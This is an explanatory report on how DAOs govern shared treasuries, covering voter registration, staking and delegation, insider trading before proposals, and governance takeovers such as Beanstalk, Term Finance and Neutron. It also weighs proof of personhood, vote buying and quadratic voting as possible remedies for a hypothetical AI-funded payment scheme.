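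Many of the missing tokens are on exchanges or in lending services, where people leave them to trade or earn interest. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, Pahari and colleagues found more tokens in these places than on the voting register. Customers usually cannot vote with tokens they keep there, but letting the exchange vote for them is also risky. When Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, registered tokens to vote at Uniswap in 2022, a public outcry led it to reverse the move and call it a mistake. Pahari and colleagues warn that Binance holds enough customer tokens to guarantee the result of a vote at Lido, where tokens don't have to be registered to vote.

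Registration rates depend heavily on how much a DAO asks of its members. Nouns and DXdao register every holder automatically. At Nexus Mutual, which checks people's identities before they can own tokens, holders had registered about 72% of the supply. At Goldfinch, which lets anyone buy tokens but requires an identity check to vote, holders had registered only about 0.4%. These are single cases, but they suggest that a fund that has already checked recipients' identities should not make them register again to vote.

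Fifteen DAOs require voters to stake their tokens, which means locking them in a contract for a time. This discourages people from buying tokens just before a vote and selling them right after, because they will still own the tokens when the consequences arrive. Pahari and colleagues found no case of someone seizing a vote by buying tokens at a DAO with staking.

Long locks are a problem because they encourage token holders to give up their votes to intermediaries. Curve, Angle and Frax give the most votes and the largest payments to people who lock their tokens for four years, and Balancer has a similar system with a one-year maximum. Few people want to give up access to their money for so long. They can instead hand their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them, keeps the votes and passes on most of the payments. In return, the holder gets a substitute token that can be sold at any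 time.

This is how Convex came to control 53% of the votes at Curve and 46% at Frax. Two other intermediaries have similar control, StakeDAO with 57% of the votes at Angle and Aura with 65% at Balancer. The customers of all three gave up their votes to get a payment and keep the freedom to sell. People who depend on money from an AI fund would have an even stronger reason to do the same if the rules allowed it.

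**Delegation.** A small holder can take part with little effort by choosing a delegate who follows every proposal. But a wallet usually has to delegate all its votes to a single address, and holders tend to choose the same well-known people. Pahari and colleagues found that in a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates' share of votes was more than 5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. The difference was 19.5 points at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software.

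In about 40% of the DAOs with delegation, however, the difference was negligible. The 0x Protocol, which lets a holder split votes among several delegates, was the only DAO where delegated votes were less concentrated than direct ones. Delegation can also bring in votes from tokens that would otherwise go unused. The evidence against delegation is therefore weaker than the evidence against optional registration or long locks. Pahari and colleagues could not observe the same DAO with and without each rule. Even the best rules would leave large holders with the tokens they received at the start.

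### Buying tokens before a proposal

People can get more votes by buying tokens. On Snapshot, a voter's power usually depends on how many tokens they held before the proposal appeared. This favors people who know about a proposal in advance, because anyone who learns of it when it is published is too late to buy votes for it.

Cong and colleagues found unusual trading in DAO tokens in the month before proposals. Total trading in a DAO's token was 16.8% above its earlier level. Trading rose 52.5% among the top tenth of voters, 17.9% among voters with little power, and 59.2% among proposal managers, the accounts that run a DAO's voting page and probably belong to its core team.

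Proposal managers and large voters seem to have had different motives for buying tokens. Proposal managers bought more before proposals that went on to raise the token's price, but not before those that lowered it. Their returns, adjusted for the market, were 9.5% higher than if they had traded shortly after the proposal appeared. Cong and colleagues call this insider trading. Large voters bought whether the price later rose or fell and made no significant short-term profit, which suggests they wanted the votes.

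When a token can be used both to vote and to make a profit, it is hard to tell why someone bought it. The researchers therefore also looked at Compound's interest-bearing tokens, which carry no votes but can change in value when a proposal passes. In the six days before a proposal, Compound voters made 6.5 times as many transactions in the affected tokens, which is good evidence that some voters traded on what they knew. The volume figures are less certain because they include transfers between wallets owned by the same person.

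### When a large holder gains by harming the rest

A large holder has a reason to protect the DAO, since a bad decision lowers the value of their own tokens, but they also have the power to take something for themselves. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* models the conflict between one large holder, the "whale", and many small ones.

A proposal would benefit the whale privately but make the DAO less valuable to everyone, for example by sending treasury money to a business the whale owns. All the small holders oppose it, so the whale needs half of all tokens to win. Buying them is expensive because each purchase raises the price of the next. The whale goes ahead only if the private gain is greater than the loss on its existing tokens plus the extra cost of trading.

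In simplified form, leaving out the cost of selling the tokens afterward, the whale goes ahead if

B > L × y + k × (½ − y)²

where B is the private gain, L is the total loss in the DAO's value, y is the whale's starting share of the tokens, and k reflects how hard the token is to buy in bulk. The last term disappears once the whale already has half the tokens. The table uses made-up values of $20 million for L and $100 million for k.

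| Whale's starting share | Loss on its own tokens | Extra cost of buying up to half | Private gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 million | $16 million | $18 million |
| 40% | $8 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| 80% | $16 million | None | $16 million |

A private gain of $12 million would tempt only the whale with a 40% share. A smaller holder would have to buy too many tokens, and a larger one would lose too much on those it already had. In the model, the risk is therefore highest when a large holder has an intermediate share.

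In the model, a longer lock also makes abuse less attractive, because the whale cannot sell quickly after the vote. Better protection attracts more users, which makes the DAO more valuable and gives the whale more to lose. Users can also leave because they expect abuse, and their departure makes abuse more likely.

Real DAOs are more vulnerable than the model suggests, because it assumes that the whale must outvote every other token. If the quorum is 4% and nobody else votes, a holder with 4% of the tokens can win without buying more. In the example above, that holder would lose only $800,000 on their own tokens, so they would profit from any private gain larger than that. Low turnout can make even a fairly small holder dangerous, unless others notice in time to vote against the proposal.

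The model also assumes that voters own the tokens they vote with. A delegate with 42% of the votes may own almost none of the tokens, and an intermediary such as Convex votes with its customers' tokens. Neither would bear much of the direct loss from a bad decision. Token holders can take their votes back from a delegate, but Convex's customers cannot get their original tokens back. Long locks may therefore deter abuse by owners while giving votes to organizations with less to lose.

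### Does concentration hurt a DAO's performance?

To test the model, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* compares the concentration of a DAO's votes in one week with the DAO's growth in the next. The main measure of growth is total value locked, the dollar value of everything users have deposited in a DAO's software. DAOs grew more slowly after weeks in which votes were more concentrated. As the model predicts, the relationship weakened at high concentration, and reversed above an HHI of about 0.67.

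The paper reports that a typical increase in concentration (one standard deviation) was associated with a fall of 3.9 percentage points in the weekly growth of deposits. That figure uses only one of the two terms for concentration in the paper's equation. With both terms, the fall is about 2 points for a DAO with average concentration, which is still large given that deposits at the average DAO shrank by 0.9% a week.

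Some other factor could have caused both whales' large share of votes and the slower growth, so the researchers looked at airdrops, in which a DAO gives tokens away to current or potential users. Votes became less concentrated after airdrops, and the link with growth remained when the researchers used only the part of concentration that airdrops and a few other factors could predict. But DAOs use airdrops to attract users, so an airdrop could increase growth even if less concentrated voting did not.

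DAOs with staking also grew faster. Their deposits grew by about 6 or 7 percentage points more per week than those of other DAOs, though locking up tokens can raise deposits automatically. Their user numbers, which locking up tokens doesn't automatically raise, grew by 3.5 to 5.7 points more.

Cong and colleagues studied DAOs during two crises, the collapse of the Luna cryptocurrency and the failure of the exchange FTX. DAOs with more unusual trading before proposals lost more of their deposits, by 18.9% after Luna and 4.6% after FTX. The researchers caution that this does not firmly prove cause and effect.

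The main evidence on the other side comes from Laturnus, who found no significant link between the concentration of token ownership and the size of a DAO's treasury after controlling for factors such as age and membership. Past concentration also did not predict later growth in the treasury. If anything, ownership became slightly more equal as treasuries grew.

Laturnus gives more weight to participation and concludes that it has a strongly positive effect once a majority of members vote. That conclusion rests on a negative coefficient for participation and a positive one for its square. However, the published summary statistics closely match the logarithms of participation and its square. If the regression used logarithms, the two terms together imply no strong positive effect at any turnout. The finding about ownership does not depend on this and is more useful.

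The two sets of results on concentration can both be right. Laturnus measured who owned tokens, while *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* measured who cast votes, and many owners never vote. One study also looked at money in the treasury, while the other looked at money that users had deposited. Unequal ownership may do little harm on its own if most large owners are passive.

Token prices provide even less evidence of harm. Madhwal and colleagues found no reliable link between the concentration of delegated votes and a token's average return. In a sample of 27 DAOs, changes in Bitcoin's price explained 25.9% of the variation in monthly returns. Adding the concentration of votes and the number of delegates raised this to only 26.2%. But the researchers compared returns since 2021 with the distribution of votes in October 2026, and votes may have been distributed quite differently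 in earlier years. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Appel and Grennan found a link between the written rules of 150 prominent DAOs and their returns around the time of proposals. Security measures and rules that made it easier to take part, such as free voting, were associated with higher returns than expected from market movements. Rules that made proposals harder to pass, such as quorums and supermajorities, were associated with lower returns. Appel and Grennan do not claim that the rules caused the difference. Investors may care about a DAO's rules even if they pay little attention to who holds the votes.

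### What a token price leaves out

A token's price is a poor guide to how a fund treats the people it is meant to serve. The price can even rise because some of those people have lost out. For example, a fund might pay $100 million a year, split equally among 10 million people who each hold one token. If voters remove 2 million people from the register and cancel their tokens, everyone else's payment rises from $10 to $12.50. The remaining tokens become more valuable, which an investor would count as good performance.

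The same problem affects the rules that Appel and Grennan associate with lower returns. A supermajority requirement may frustrate investors by slowing new projects, but it could also stop a narrow majority from redirecting other people's payments. Growth in deposits is no better a measure, because an AI fund would exist to pay money out.

A fairer test would examine who received their payments, who lost them through a vote, and how often large voters overruled small ones. Laturnus comes closest to answering the last question, finding that smaller voters seldom opposed what a voter with a majority wanted. That is somewhat reassuring about the people who voted, but it doesn't show what the larger number who didn't vote wanted.

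## How have DAO treasuries been taken over by vote?

Low turnout makes a DAO cheap to take over. An outsider who buys more votes than the members cast can pass a proposal that sends the DAO's money to the outsider's wallet. The smart contracts then pay out as they would for an ordinary grant. Attackers won votes like this at at least four projects in 2026. At one, they spent about $1,000 on votes and took more than $8 million.

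### What it costs to outvote a DAO

A takeover is profitable if

E > C − R

where E is the money the attacker can extract, C is the cost of getting enough votes, and R is what the attacker recovers by selling the tokens afterward.

C depends heavily on turnout. If all of a DAO's votes are worth V and members cast a share t of them, outvoting those members costs slightly more than t × V. Suppose V is $100 million, turnout is 5% and the treasury holds $50 million. Members cast $5 million worth of votes, so an attacker needs slightly more than $5 million worth of tokens to take the treasury. Even if heavy buying raised the total cost by half, to $7.5 million, and the tokens were worthless after the attack, the attacker would make $42.5 million.

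At a turnout of 50%, the same attack would cost about $50 million and would no longer be profitable. Turnout above 50% adds no protection, because someone with just over half of all tokens wins however many others vote. High turnout alone may therefore not deter an attacker if a treasury is worth much more than half of its DAO's tokens.

The attacker also has to meet the quorum. With a quorum of 10%, the DAO in this example would cost at least $10 million to take over, even if nobody else voted.

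E can be smaller or larger than the treasury. A treasury full of the DAO's own tokens is worth less to a thief than its market value, because selling them would push the price down. But votes often control other money too, such as deposits users have made in the DAO's software, so a project can be worth attacking even if its treasury is empty.

### What earlier attackers exploited

*SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at ETH Zurich, covers 28 attacks and other incidents at DAOs on four blockchains. In 14 of them, someone used tokens they had bought, borrowed or already owned to control a vote. Nine involved misleading voters or faults in voting websites, nine involved flaws in code, and four involved bribery. Eight incidents used more than one method, so these figures add up to more than 28. The researchers found the incidents by searching the web and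 asking experts, so the survey shows which methods attackers have used but not how often DAOs come under attack.

Many DAOs pay outside firms to audit their software. Feichtinger and colleagues found that almost all the critical flaws these audits uncovered were in code, and that audits which found no critical flaws had a similar focus. An auditor can confirm that a contract counts votes correctly without checking whether someone could buy a majority of those votes for less than the treasury is worth. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a DAO is safe from a takeover.

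The researchers also measured how exposed 26 DAOs were on March 31, 2024. Excluding each DAO's own tokens, only Ampleforth's treasury was worth more than all its delegated votes, at about five times their value. Uniswap's treasury was worth 187% of its delegated votes, but it consisted entirely of UNI, Uniswap's own token. At ENS, which manages names for blockchain addresses, the figure fell from 252% to 10% without the DAO's own tokens. Many DAOs therefore have some accidental protection, because an attack would reduce the value of the tokens the attacker stole. A fund that held dollars or company shares would not have that protection.

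Buying enough votes could also be difficult. Uniswap's exchange did not have enough tokens on sale to outvote all the delegated votes in any of the DAOs, and it had enough to outvote the number that members usually cast in only two. These figures understate what an attacker could buy, because they leave out tokens on exchanges run by companies. In six of the DAOs, at least one holder had no need to buy tokens, because that holder already owned more than all other holders had delegated and could have gained a majority by registering them. Such a holder could win before anyone responded, because members cannot delegate more tokens to a vote once it has begun.

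### Beanstalk and Indexed Finance

An attacker who borrows votes may need very little of their own money. On April 17, 2022, someone took over Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency with a stable target price. The attacker used a flash loan of about $1 billion, which needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same blockchain transaction. The loan gave the attacker two thirds of the votes, and an emergency rule let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately. The attacker could therefore pass a proposal, take Beanstalk's money and repay the loan before anyone else could act. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the attack caused about $182 million in damage and earned the attacker about $76 million.

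The loan reduced C − R in the condition above to little more than a fee. Higher turnout would have helped only if members had cast a huge number of votes in advance. A delay before voting starts, such as Uniswap's two-day wait, is a much better defense because nobody can keep a flash loan open for that long. Beanstalk's emergency rule was presumably meant to help members respond quickly to a crisis, but it removed the time they needed to stop this attack.

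Members of Indexed Finance, which managed portfolios of cryptocurrencies, had time to stop a takeover. Interest in the project had faded after a hack in 2021, but its DAO still controlled various tokens. On November 16, 2023, an attacker spent ten hours buying voting tokens and proposed taking control of the DAO's assets. One of the founders appealed to members, who narrowly voted the proposal down.

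Six days later, a second attacker bought more tokens and made a similar proposal, and this time members could not find enough votes to stop it. But they had already proposed sending the assets to a contract that nobody controlled, which would put the money out of reach forever. That proposal would take effect first, and the second attacker had bought tokens too late to vote on it, so the attacker could win and still get nothing. After negotiations, the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000, and the DAO moved the assets to a wallet that former contributors jointly controlled.

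Indexed Finance's members saved their treasury from two attacks by luck and by threatening to destroy the treasury themselves. The attacks still led them to stop governing by token vote.

Other attackers have relied on members not reading proposals. Synthetify's DAO had been inactive for months when an attacker bought more tokens than its three largest holders had. The attacker then made more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months, and nobody else voted on any of them. In October 2023, the attacker used another proposal to take the DAO's assets, again without opposition. At Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, members voted for a malicious proposal in May 2023 because it closely resembled one they had already approved. Higher turnout therefore protects a DAO only if voters understand the proposals.

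### Four takeovers in 2026

In the four cases below, the DAO's software treated the attacker's proposal as valid. The ratio is the value of the assets taken divided by the reported cost of the votes.

| Project | Date in 2026 | Cost of votes | Assets taken | Ratio | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonkDAO | Announced July 6 | $4.4 million | $20 million | 4.5 | Exchanges paused transfers; no recovery reported |
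| Term Finance | August 23 | About $976 | $8.47 million | 8,700 | The attacker still had most of the ETH in early September |
| Neutron | September 22 | $20,199 | $9.5 million | 470 | The attacker got away with about $1.8 million |
| Hifi Finance | Reported October 29 | Not reported | About $1 million | Unknown | No recovery reported |

**BonkDAO** manages a treasury of BONK, a cryptocurrency on the Solana blockchain. It estimated that it lost $20 million in an attack, according to The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026). Halborn, a security firm, traced the loss to a proposal submitted on June 30. The proposal's stated purpose was to reward people who voted for it, but it also included an instruction to send 4.43 trillion BONK to the attacker. It needed votes equal to about 1% of all BONK, and the attacker bought that much BONK on two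 exchanges for about $4.4 million.

This is close to a textbook case, because the cost of meeting the quorum was in effect the price of the treasury. At the same token price, meeting a 5% quorum would have cost about $22 million, more than the attack brought in, though a quorum that high might also have blocked ordinary proposals. The attacker's net cost was probably below $4.4 million, since they could resell the BONK they had bought, although both those tokens and the stolen ones would lose value if the price fell. *BonkDAO*, an article on Rekt, a website that covers cryptocurrency thefts, notes that 18,000 people had six days to notice the proposal.

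**Term Finance** is a lending service that let people deposit money in shared pools, or vaults, each with its own DAO. The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) reported that proposals faced a seven-day delay and depositors could veto them, but neither safeguard stopped the attack.

Depositors could vote only if they converted their vault shares into a separate voting token, and almost none of them did. Nexus Mutual, which sells cover against such attacks, found that five earlier veto proposals had attracted no votes. According to its *Term Finance Governance Takeover*, only one account could vote in the main vault for ETH, Ethereum's currency, and it held 0.05 voting tokens. The attacker deposited 0.5 ETH and converted the shares, which gave them 90.7% of the votes. In five vaults for USDC, a digital dollar, a deposit of $5 each was enough to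 win every vote.

Rekt's *Term Labs* lists a 50% threshold for approval, a 5% quorum and a voting period of about six days. The quorum was 5% of converted tokens rather than of deposits, so it did not get harder to meet as deposits grew. The seven-day delay offered no protection because a successful proposal could remove it. The attacker's proposal looked routine, but its first instructions cut the delay to zero. Another project, Token of Power, had no timelock, and Bitcoinist reported that an attacker who bought a majority of its votes drained about $1.58 million.

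Estimates of what the Term attacker paid vary. Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface* gives about $951, the reported value of 0.5 ETH on August 17. Nexus Mutual's report gives less than $30, which covers the USDC vaults but leaves out the 0.5 ETH. The two deposits total about $976, which gives the table's ratio of 8,700. That ratio is approximate because the $951 figure implies a price of about $1,900 per ETH, while the loss estimate implies nearly $2,400. In ETH alone, the attacker took about 5,700 times what they deposited. Rekt noted that Term Labs, the company behind the service, had confirmed the attack but had not published a full explanation, so these figures come from outsiders who studied the public ledger.

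Free-riding does not fully explain why nobody stopped the attack. Nexus Mutual reports that the ETH vault's largest depositor converted 2,837 shares into votes more than an hour after the money was gone. Before the attack, those shares were worth about 2,924 ETH, apparently almost the whole vault, so the depositor had a strong reason to vote and could have cast nearly 6,000 times as many votes as the attacker. The account may have held money for many people, but whoever controlled it had not registered to vote in time. Late conversions by depositors did save two other ETH vaults.

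Depositors in the ETH vault lost most of their money. Term Labs closed the affected vaults and cut the value of the ETH vault's shares by 97.1%. Anmol (2026), in *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)*, found that the attacker had sent 300 ETH and the proceeds from the USDC vaults through Tornado Cash, but had not moved most of the ETH. Term Labs later said that the affected vaults' fixed-rate lending positions had been restored (OneKey, *Term Labs Says Affected Vault Fixed-Rate Lending Positions Have Been Restored*). These positions appear to be loans that the vaults had made, rather than the stolen money.

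**Neutron** is a blockchain whose developers moved it to long-term maintenance in June 2026. On September 22, an attacker passed a proposal that gave them control of two applications on it, Astroport and Drop. *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026) reports that the votes cost $20,199. The initial losses were $9.5 million, which put $470 at risk for every dollar spent on votes. The attacker extracted only about a fifth of the money, or around $90 for every dollar spent.

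Neutron's votes had become cheap while the applications they controlled still held millions of dollars. Any DAO can end up in this position if its token loses value faster than users withdraw their deposits. The DAO can become unsafe without any change to its rules, so a comparison made at launch between its assets and the cost of buying enough votes to control it soon goes out of date.

The **Hifi Finance** case is the least certain of the four. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* relies on one blockchain researcher, known as Spreek, who reported that an attacker won a last-minute vote and created 25 million new governance tokens. About $1 million in users' collateral then moved. Hifi had been vulnerable for years. In March 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues found three holders who each owned more tokens than the total delegated for voting, which was only about 4% of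 the supply.

A last-minute vote works because DAO members can usually see the running total. Opponents may not bother to vote against a proposal that seems certain to fail, and if a large holder then votes for it just before voting closes, the opponents have no time to respond.

If BonkDAO and Hifi recovered nothing, the four attackers kept about $31 million, a little over 0.1% of what all DAO treasuries held in March 2025. Some of that money came from users' deposits rather than treasuries. News reports also cover successful attacks with very high returns more often than failed ones. These cases therefore do not show that most DAOs are about to lose their money. But the $20 million loss at BonkDAO shows that a project can be worth attacking even if it has not been abandoned, and Term's losses show that a delay and a veto can fail if the rules around them are badly designed.

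### Who stopped the Neutron losses

Neutron's users kept most of their money because validators, the operators of a blockchain and often companies, halted two blockchains. Neutron's validators halted it soon after the attack, trapping an estimated $5 million. The attacker had already moved some of the money to Cosmos Hub, a separate blockchain, so its validators halted it for more than 24 hours, although it had no security fault of its own.

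White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the Hub's validators also moved about 1.73 million ATOM, the Hub's currency, from the attacker's wallet to a wallet controlled by a group of validator companies. Toon, writing on the day the Hub restarted, gives a lower figure of 1.2 million ATOM, worth over $2.2 million.

This was a good result for Neutron's users, but it weakens one of the main arguments for putting a fund on a blockchain. No single operator could have reversed the attacker's payments, but a group of operators acting together did, after the software had approved the transfer. The same group could block a payment that members had legitimately voted for, perhaps under pressure from a government, so a fund's members would have to trust these operators as well as the contracts and the voters. Everyone else on Cosmos Hub also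 lost access to their money for a day because of a vote at another project.

Blockchain communities have used such powers since the first DAO. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, and took about $50 million. Most of the Ethereum community switched to a new version of the blockchain that undid the theft. Those who objected kept the old version going as Ethereum Classic. The decision had much broader participation than the one at Cosmos Hub. Still, it showed that people could overrule what a smart contract had done if enough of them agreed.

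*Legitimate Overrides*, a dataset of emergency responses to attacks of all kinds, records 705 attacks between 2016 and 2026 that caused $78.81 billion in losses. The 137 interventions in the dataset saved an estimated $2.51 billion, about 3% of the amount lost, so Neutron's users were unusually lucky.

Small groups also led the response in the other cases. The exchanges Upbit and Kraken paused withdrawals of BONK, and Term Labs removed the DAOs' powers over its vaults. Castro (2026), in *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?*, reported after the BonkDAO attack that several large DAOs had already moved toward more centralized structures. Centralizing is a sensible response to the risk of a takeover, but it leaves members less to decide. A DAO that depends on a company or committee to rescue it has to explain why its rescuer should not hold the money itself. The best answer is that members can limit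 the rescuer's powers, for example by letting it delay a payment but not make one.

### Dividing the treasury and closing the project

Members can also empty a treasury without deceiving or outbidding anyone. DigixDAO's token holders voted to dissolve the organization and return all the ETH in its treasury to themselves. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the ETH was worth more than all of DigixDAO's governance tokens.

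Suppose a DAO has a treasury of $50 million and 100 million tokens that trade at 40 cents each. If members vote to close the DAO and divide the treasury equally among the tokens, each token pays 50 cents. Existing holders gain 10 cents a token, and outsiders have a reason to buy tokens and vote for closure. Nobody loses their share, so Feichtinger and colleagues do not count this as an attack. But only people who hold tokens when the money is divided get a share. If an AI fund worked this way, its current members could spend everything and leave nothing for people born later.

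A majority could also vote to keep the minority's share. If a DAO's delegated votes are worth $80 million and its treasury holds $50 million in other assets, a group with just over half the votes owns about $40 million worth of tokens. By taking the whole treasury, the group would gain about $10 million even if its tokens became worthless. Such a theft can be profitable whenever the treasury is worth more than half the value of the delegated votes. In March 2024, Ampleforth's treasury was far above that threshold, and Gitcoin's, at 41% of the value of its delegated votes, was not far below it. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no DAO where this had happened. One likely reason is that many delegates are publicly known and would risk their reputations or prosecution, and calculations based on token prices leave out those risks.

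The Abracadabra case is more contentious because people disagree about whether the vote was valid. Abracadabra issued MIM, a digital currency with a target price of $1. In late September 2026, the team running the project proposed closing it and paying MIM holders four cents on the dollar. The proposal received about 100 million votes, far below the quorum of 3 billion.

The team tried again in October with a quorum of 300 million SPELL, Abracadabra's governance token, worth about $26,000. Only two accounts voted, according to *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026). The proposal's author cast 100 million votes, and a wallet labeled as the project's treasury cast another 296 million. Money from the treasury wallet had also paid for most of the author's tokens. Many DAOs exclude treasury tokens from voting because whoever manages the treasury can otherwise use the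 members' own assets to outvote them.

The team had a good argument for changing the quorum, because only about 1 billion SPELL existed and no proposal could have received 3 billion votes. The team also could not change the setting on Snapshot, the voting website, because former colleagues held the keys and did not respond. But the proposal that lowered the quorum also needed the lower quorum to pass, and a quorum does not restrain anyone if a proposal can set its own. Snapshot still shows the result as "rejected".

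The proposal offered MIM holders 4 cents per MIM, based on $900,000 in assets behind 22 million MIM. White reports that it left out about $8.3 million that wallets under Abracadabra's control had moved in July without explanation. Including that money would have raised the payment to about 42 cents per MIM. MIM holders could not vote on the offer unless they also owned SPELL.

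## Would one vote per person or stronger safeguards fix these faults?

These takeovers were possible because DAOs let anyone buy votes. If a DAO gave each person one vote instead, an outsider could not win simply by buying votes on an exchange. But one person can pose as many by creating thousands of blockchain addresses, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. *Identity Amortization* (2026) cites a result by Douceur that a network without a central authority cannot, in general, prevent such attacks. One vote per person therefore depends on an outside identity check, and whoever runs that check gains power over the DAO.

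### How to show that an account belongs to one person

A proof of personhood checks that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. World ID relies on the Orb's iris scans. World's system turns each scan into a code and looks for a close match among the codes of people already registered. Several computers can make this comparison together while each stores only code fragments that are meaningless on their own. *BioBind* (2026) cites a 2024 paper on scaling private checks of iris codes to millions of users.

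Proof of Humanity, a register that opened on Ethereum in 2021, relies on existing members to vouch for applicants, who also submit a photo and a short video and pay a deposit. Anyone can then challenge the application, and disputes go to Kleros, an online court whose jurors are token holders. People on the register received a steady stream of a token called UBI, named after universal basic income. As with WLD, its value depended on what buyers would pay.

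Members of Proof of Humanity's DAO had one vote each, which they could delegate. The DAO still split after people close to Kleros and people close to Democracy Earth, the nonprofit that helped launch the register, fell out over how to run the project. Equal votes had prevented anyone from buying control but did not ensure that the losing side would accept a result. A split is particularly awkward for a basic income, because whoever provides the money has to choose which of two registers to trust, and a person on both might be paid twice.

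Some evidence suggests that voting power stays more evenly spread when each person has one vote. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) compared voting power at ten DAOs. Voting power became more concentrated over time where votes depended on tokens, and less concentrated under one person, one vote. But part of that improvement is arithmetic. When each person has one vote, a majority of 1,000 voters is 501 people, and that number rises as more people vote. The comparison doesn't show that members made better decisions, and ten DAOs are a small sample.

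### False accounts, rented accounts and people left out

Both kinds of check can admit people who don't exist. *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* (2026) warns that an attacker could use a stolen iris code to create a fake iris image, or submit the same code repeatedly under different names if the system is poorly protected. The victim cannot replace their iris as they could a password. With vouching, a few fake members can admit many more. Some defenses look for large groups of accounts with few links to everyone else, since inventing people is easier than persuading real members to vouch for them. AI-generated video also makes a recording of an applicant much weaker evidence than it was in 2021.

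A real person can pass the check and then let someone else use the account. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the guarantees of a system like World ID hold only if people cannot resell their credentials, share them, or let software use them. Suppose a fund has 18 million members, as many people as World has verified, and 5% of them vote. An attacker could outvote those 900,000 people by renting slightly more than 900,000 unused accounts. At $10 each, that would cost about $9 million, less than 1% of a $1 billion treasury. The owners might ask for less, because they weren't planning to vote.

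A fund could make renting harder by requiring a new scan before every vote. But members would then need to reach a scanner each time, so turnout would probably fall. A scan also can't detect whether somebody has offered to pay the member to vote a particular way.

Stricter checks also leave out more real people. World has verified only about one in 450 people worldwide. Regulators' restrictions exclude some people, while others live where there is no Orb or don't want to hand over biometric data. A vouching system is hard to join for someone who knows no members. Someone whom a personhood check wrongly rejects may not know why, unlike a person who can't vote in a token-based DAO because they have no token. They may also lose both a vote and a payment they are entitled to, so a fund would need an appeals process run by people who can examine other evidence.

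### Why small voters may sell cheaply

An attacker who can't create or rent accounts can still pay account owners to vote a certain way, and small voters may accept very little. Suppose a proposal would steal $100 million from a fund with 10 million equal members, so that each member would lose $10. An attacker offers $1 for each vote in favor. If one member's vote has a one-in-100,000 chance of deciding the result, selling it costs that member an expected hundredth of a cent, far less than the dollar offered.

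If slightly more than half the members accept, the attacker pays about $5 million and takes $100 million. Each seller gains $1 but loses $10. They would all have been better off refusing, but one member's refusal would have changed little. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute this argument to Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Spreading votes widely, which is the purpose of one vote per person, can therefore make each vote cheaper to buy.

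Businesses have made this trade easier. Paladin Lending lets token holders deposit their tokens in a pool. A customer pays a fee to use the votes, and a smart contract returns the tokens to the pool when the fee runs out. The customer needs no collateral because they never get access to the tokens themselves. Feichtinger and colleagues found that Paladin's pools held too few tokens for someone to carry out an attack with those tokens alone.

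Other members can at least see this kind of vote buying on the public ledger. In early 2022, someone borrowed a large amount of MakerDAO's token, apparently to influence a vote, but returned it without voting after others noticed. A "Dark DAO" would remove that protection by buying votes secretly. It could, for example, hold the seller's voting key in secure hardware that votes as the buyer wants and reveals nothing to outsiders. Other members would see thousands of ordinary-looking votes and have no reason to respond. Researchers have built prototypes. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of none in use, though a successful one would be hard to find.

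Secret ballots discourage bribery in national elections because a voter can take the money and vote the other way without the buyer knowing. Most DAO votes are public, so a buyer can check how someone voted. Hiding votes until voting closes would stop people from following the running total, but a buyer could still check individual votes afterward. To prevent that, a DAO would have to hide individual votes permanently and make it impossible for voters to prove how they voted.

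### Quadratic voting

Equal votes also give no extra weight to people who care a great deal about a decision. Quadratic voting is meant to fix this. Each member receives a budget of credits to spread across several proposals, and *n* votes on one proposal cost *n*² credits, so each extra vote costs more than the last. In Tally's examples, 2 votes cost 4 credits, 5 votes cost 25 and 10 votes cost 100.

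The square comes from asking what price would lead people to buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose a result is worth v to a member, and one more vote raises the chance of getting it by p. That vote is worth p × v, so the member keeps buying until

cost of the next vote = p × v

If p is roughly the same for everyone, a member who cares twice as much should buy twice as many votes. This happens only if the price of the next vote rises in proportion to the number already bought, which makes the total price of *n* votes proportional to *n*². With a flat price, anyone who thought a vote worth buying would spend their whole budget. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that only the square works this way for all distributions of preferences, assuming no voter can affect the price of influence.

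DAOs can apply a similar rule to tokens by giving each person votes equal to the square root of their holding. A million tokens then give 1,000 votes, compared with one vote for a single token. The rule fails if a holder can split tokens across several accounts. The table shows this for 100 credits or tokens.

| Accounts | Credits in each | Votes from each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
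| 4 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 25 | 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

A large holder who secretly splits their tokens among many accounts can gain more power under the square-root rule than under ordinary token voting, even though the rule is meant to limit large holders. If one large holder has 10,000 tokens and 100 honest members have 100 each, the two sides tie under token-weighted voting. Under the square-root rule, the large holder has 100 votes and the members have 1,000 in total. But if the large holder spreads the tokens over 10,000 accounts, they get 10,000 votes, or 91% of the new total.

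Gitcoin has used the same idea to distribute donations to open-source projects. Its quadratic funding formula adds up the square roots of all the gifts to a project and then squares the total:

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²

Here each c is one person's gift. If 100 people give $1 each, the formula produces $10,000, and a matching pool covers as much of the $9,900 difference as it can. If one person gives $100, the formula produces $100, so the pool adds nothing. But one person using 100 accounts, a tactic known as a Sybil attack, can make a $100 gift look like broad support. This gives dishonest applicants a strong reason to create fake accounts, and Gitcoin built an identity tool, Passport, to help detect them. Gitcoin's *Quadratic Voting* claims resistance to Sybil attacks only when the method is combined with identity checks.

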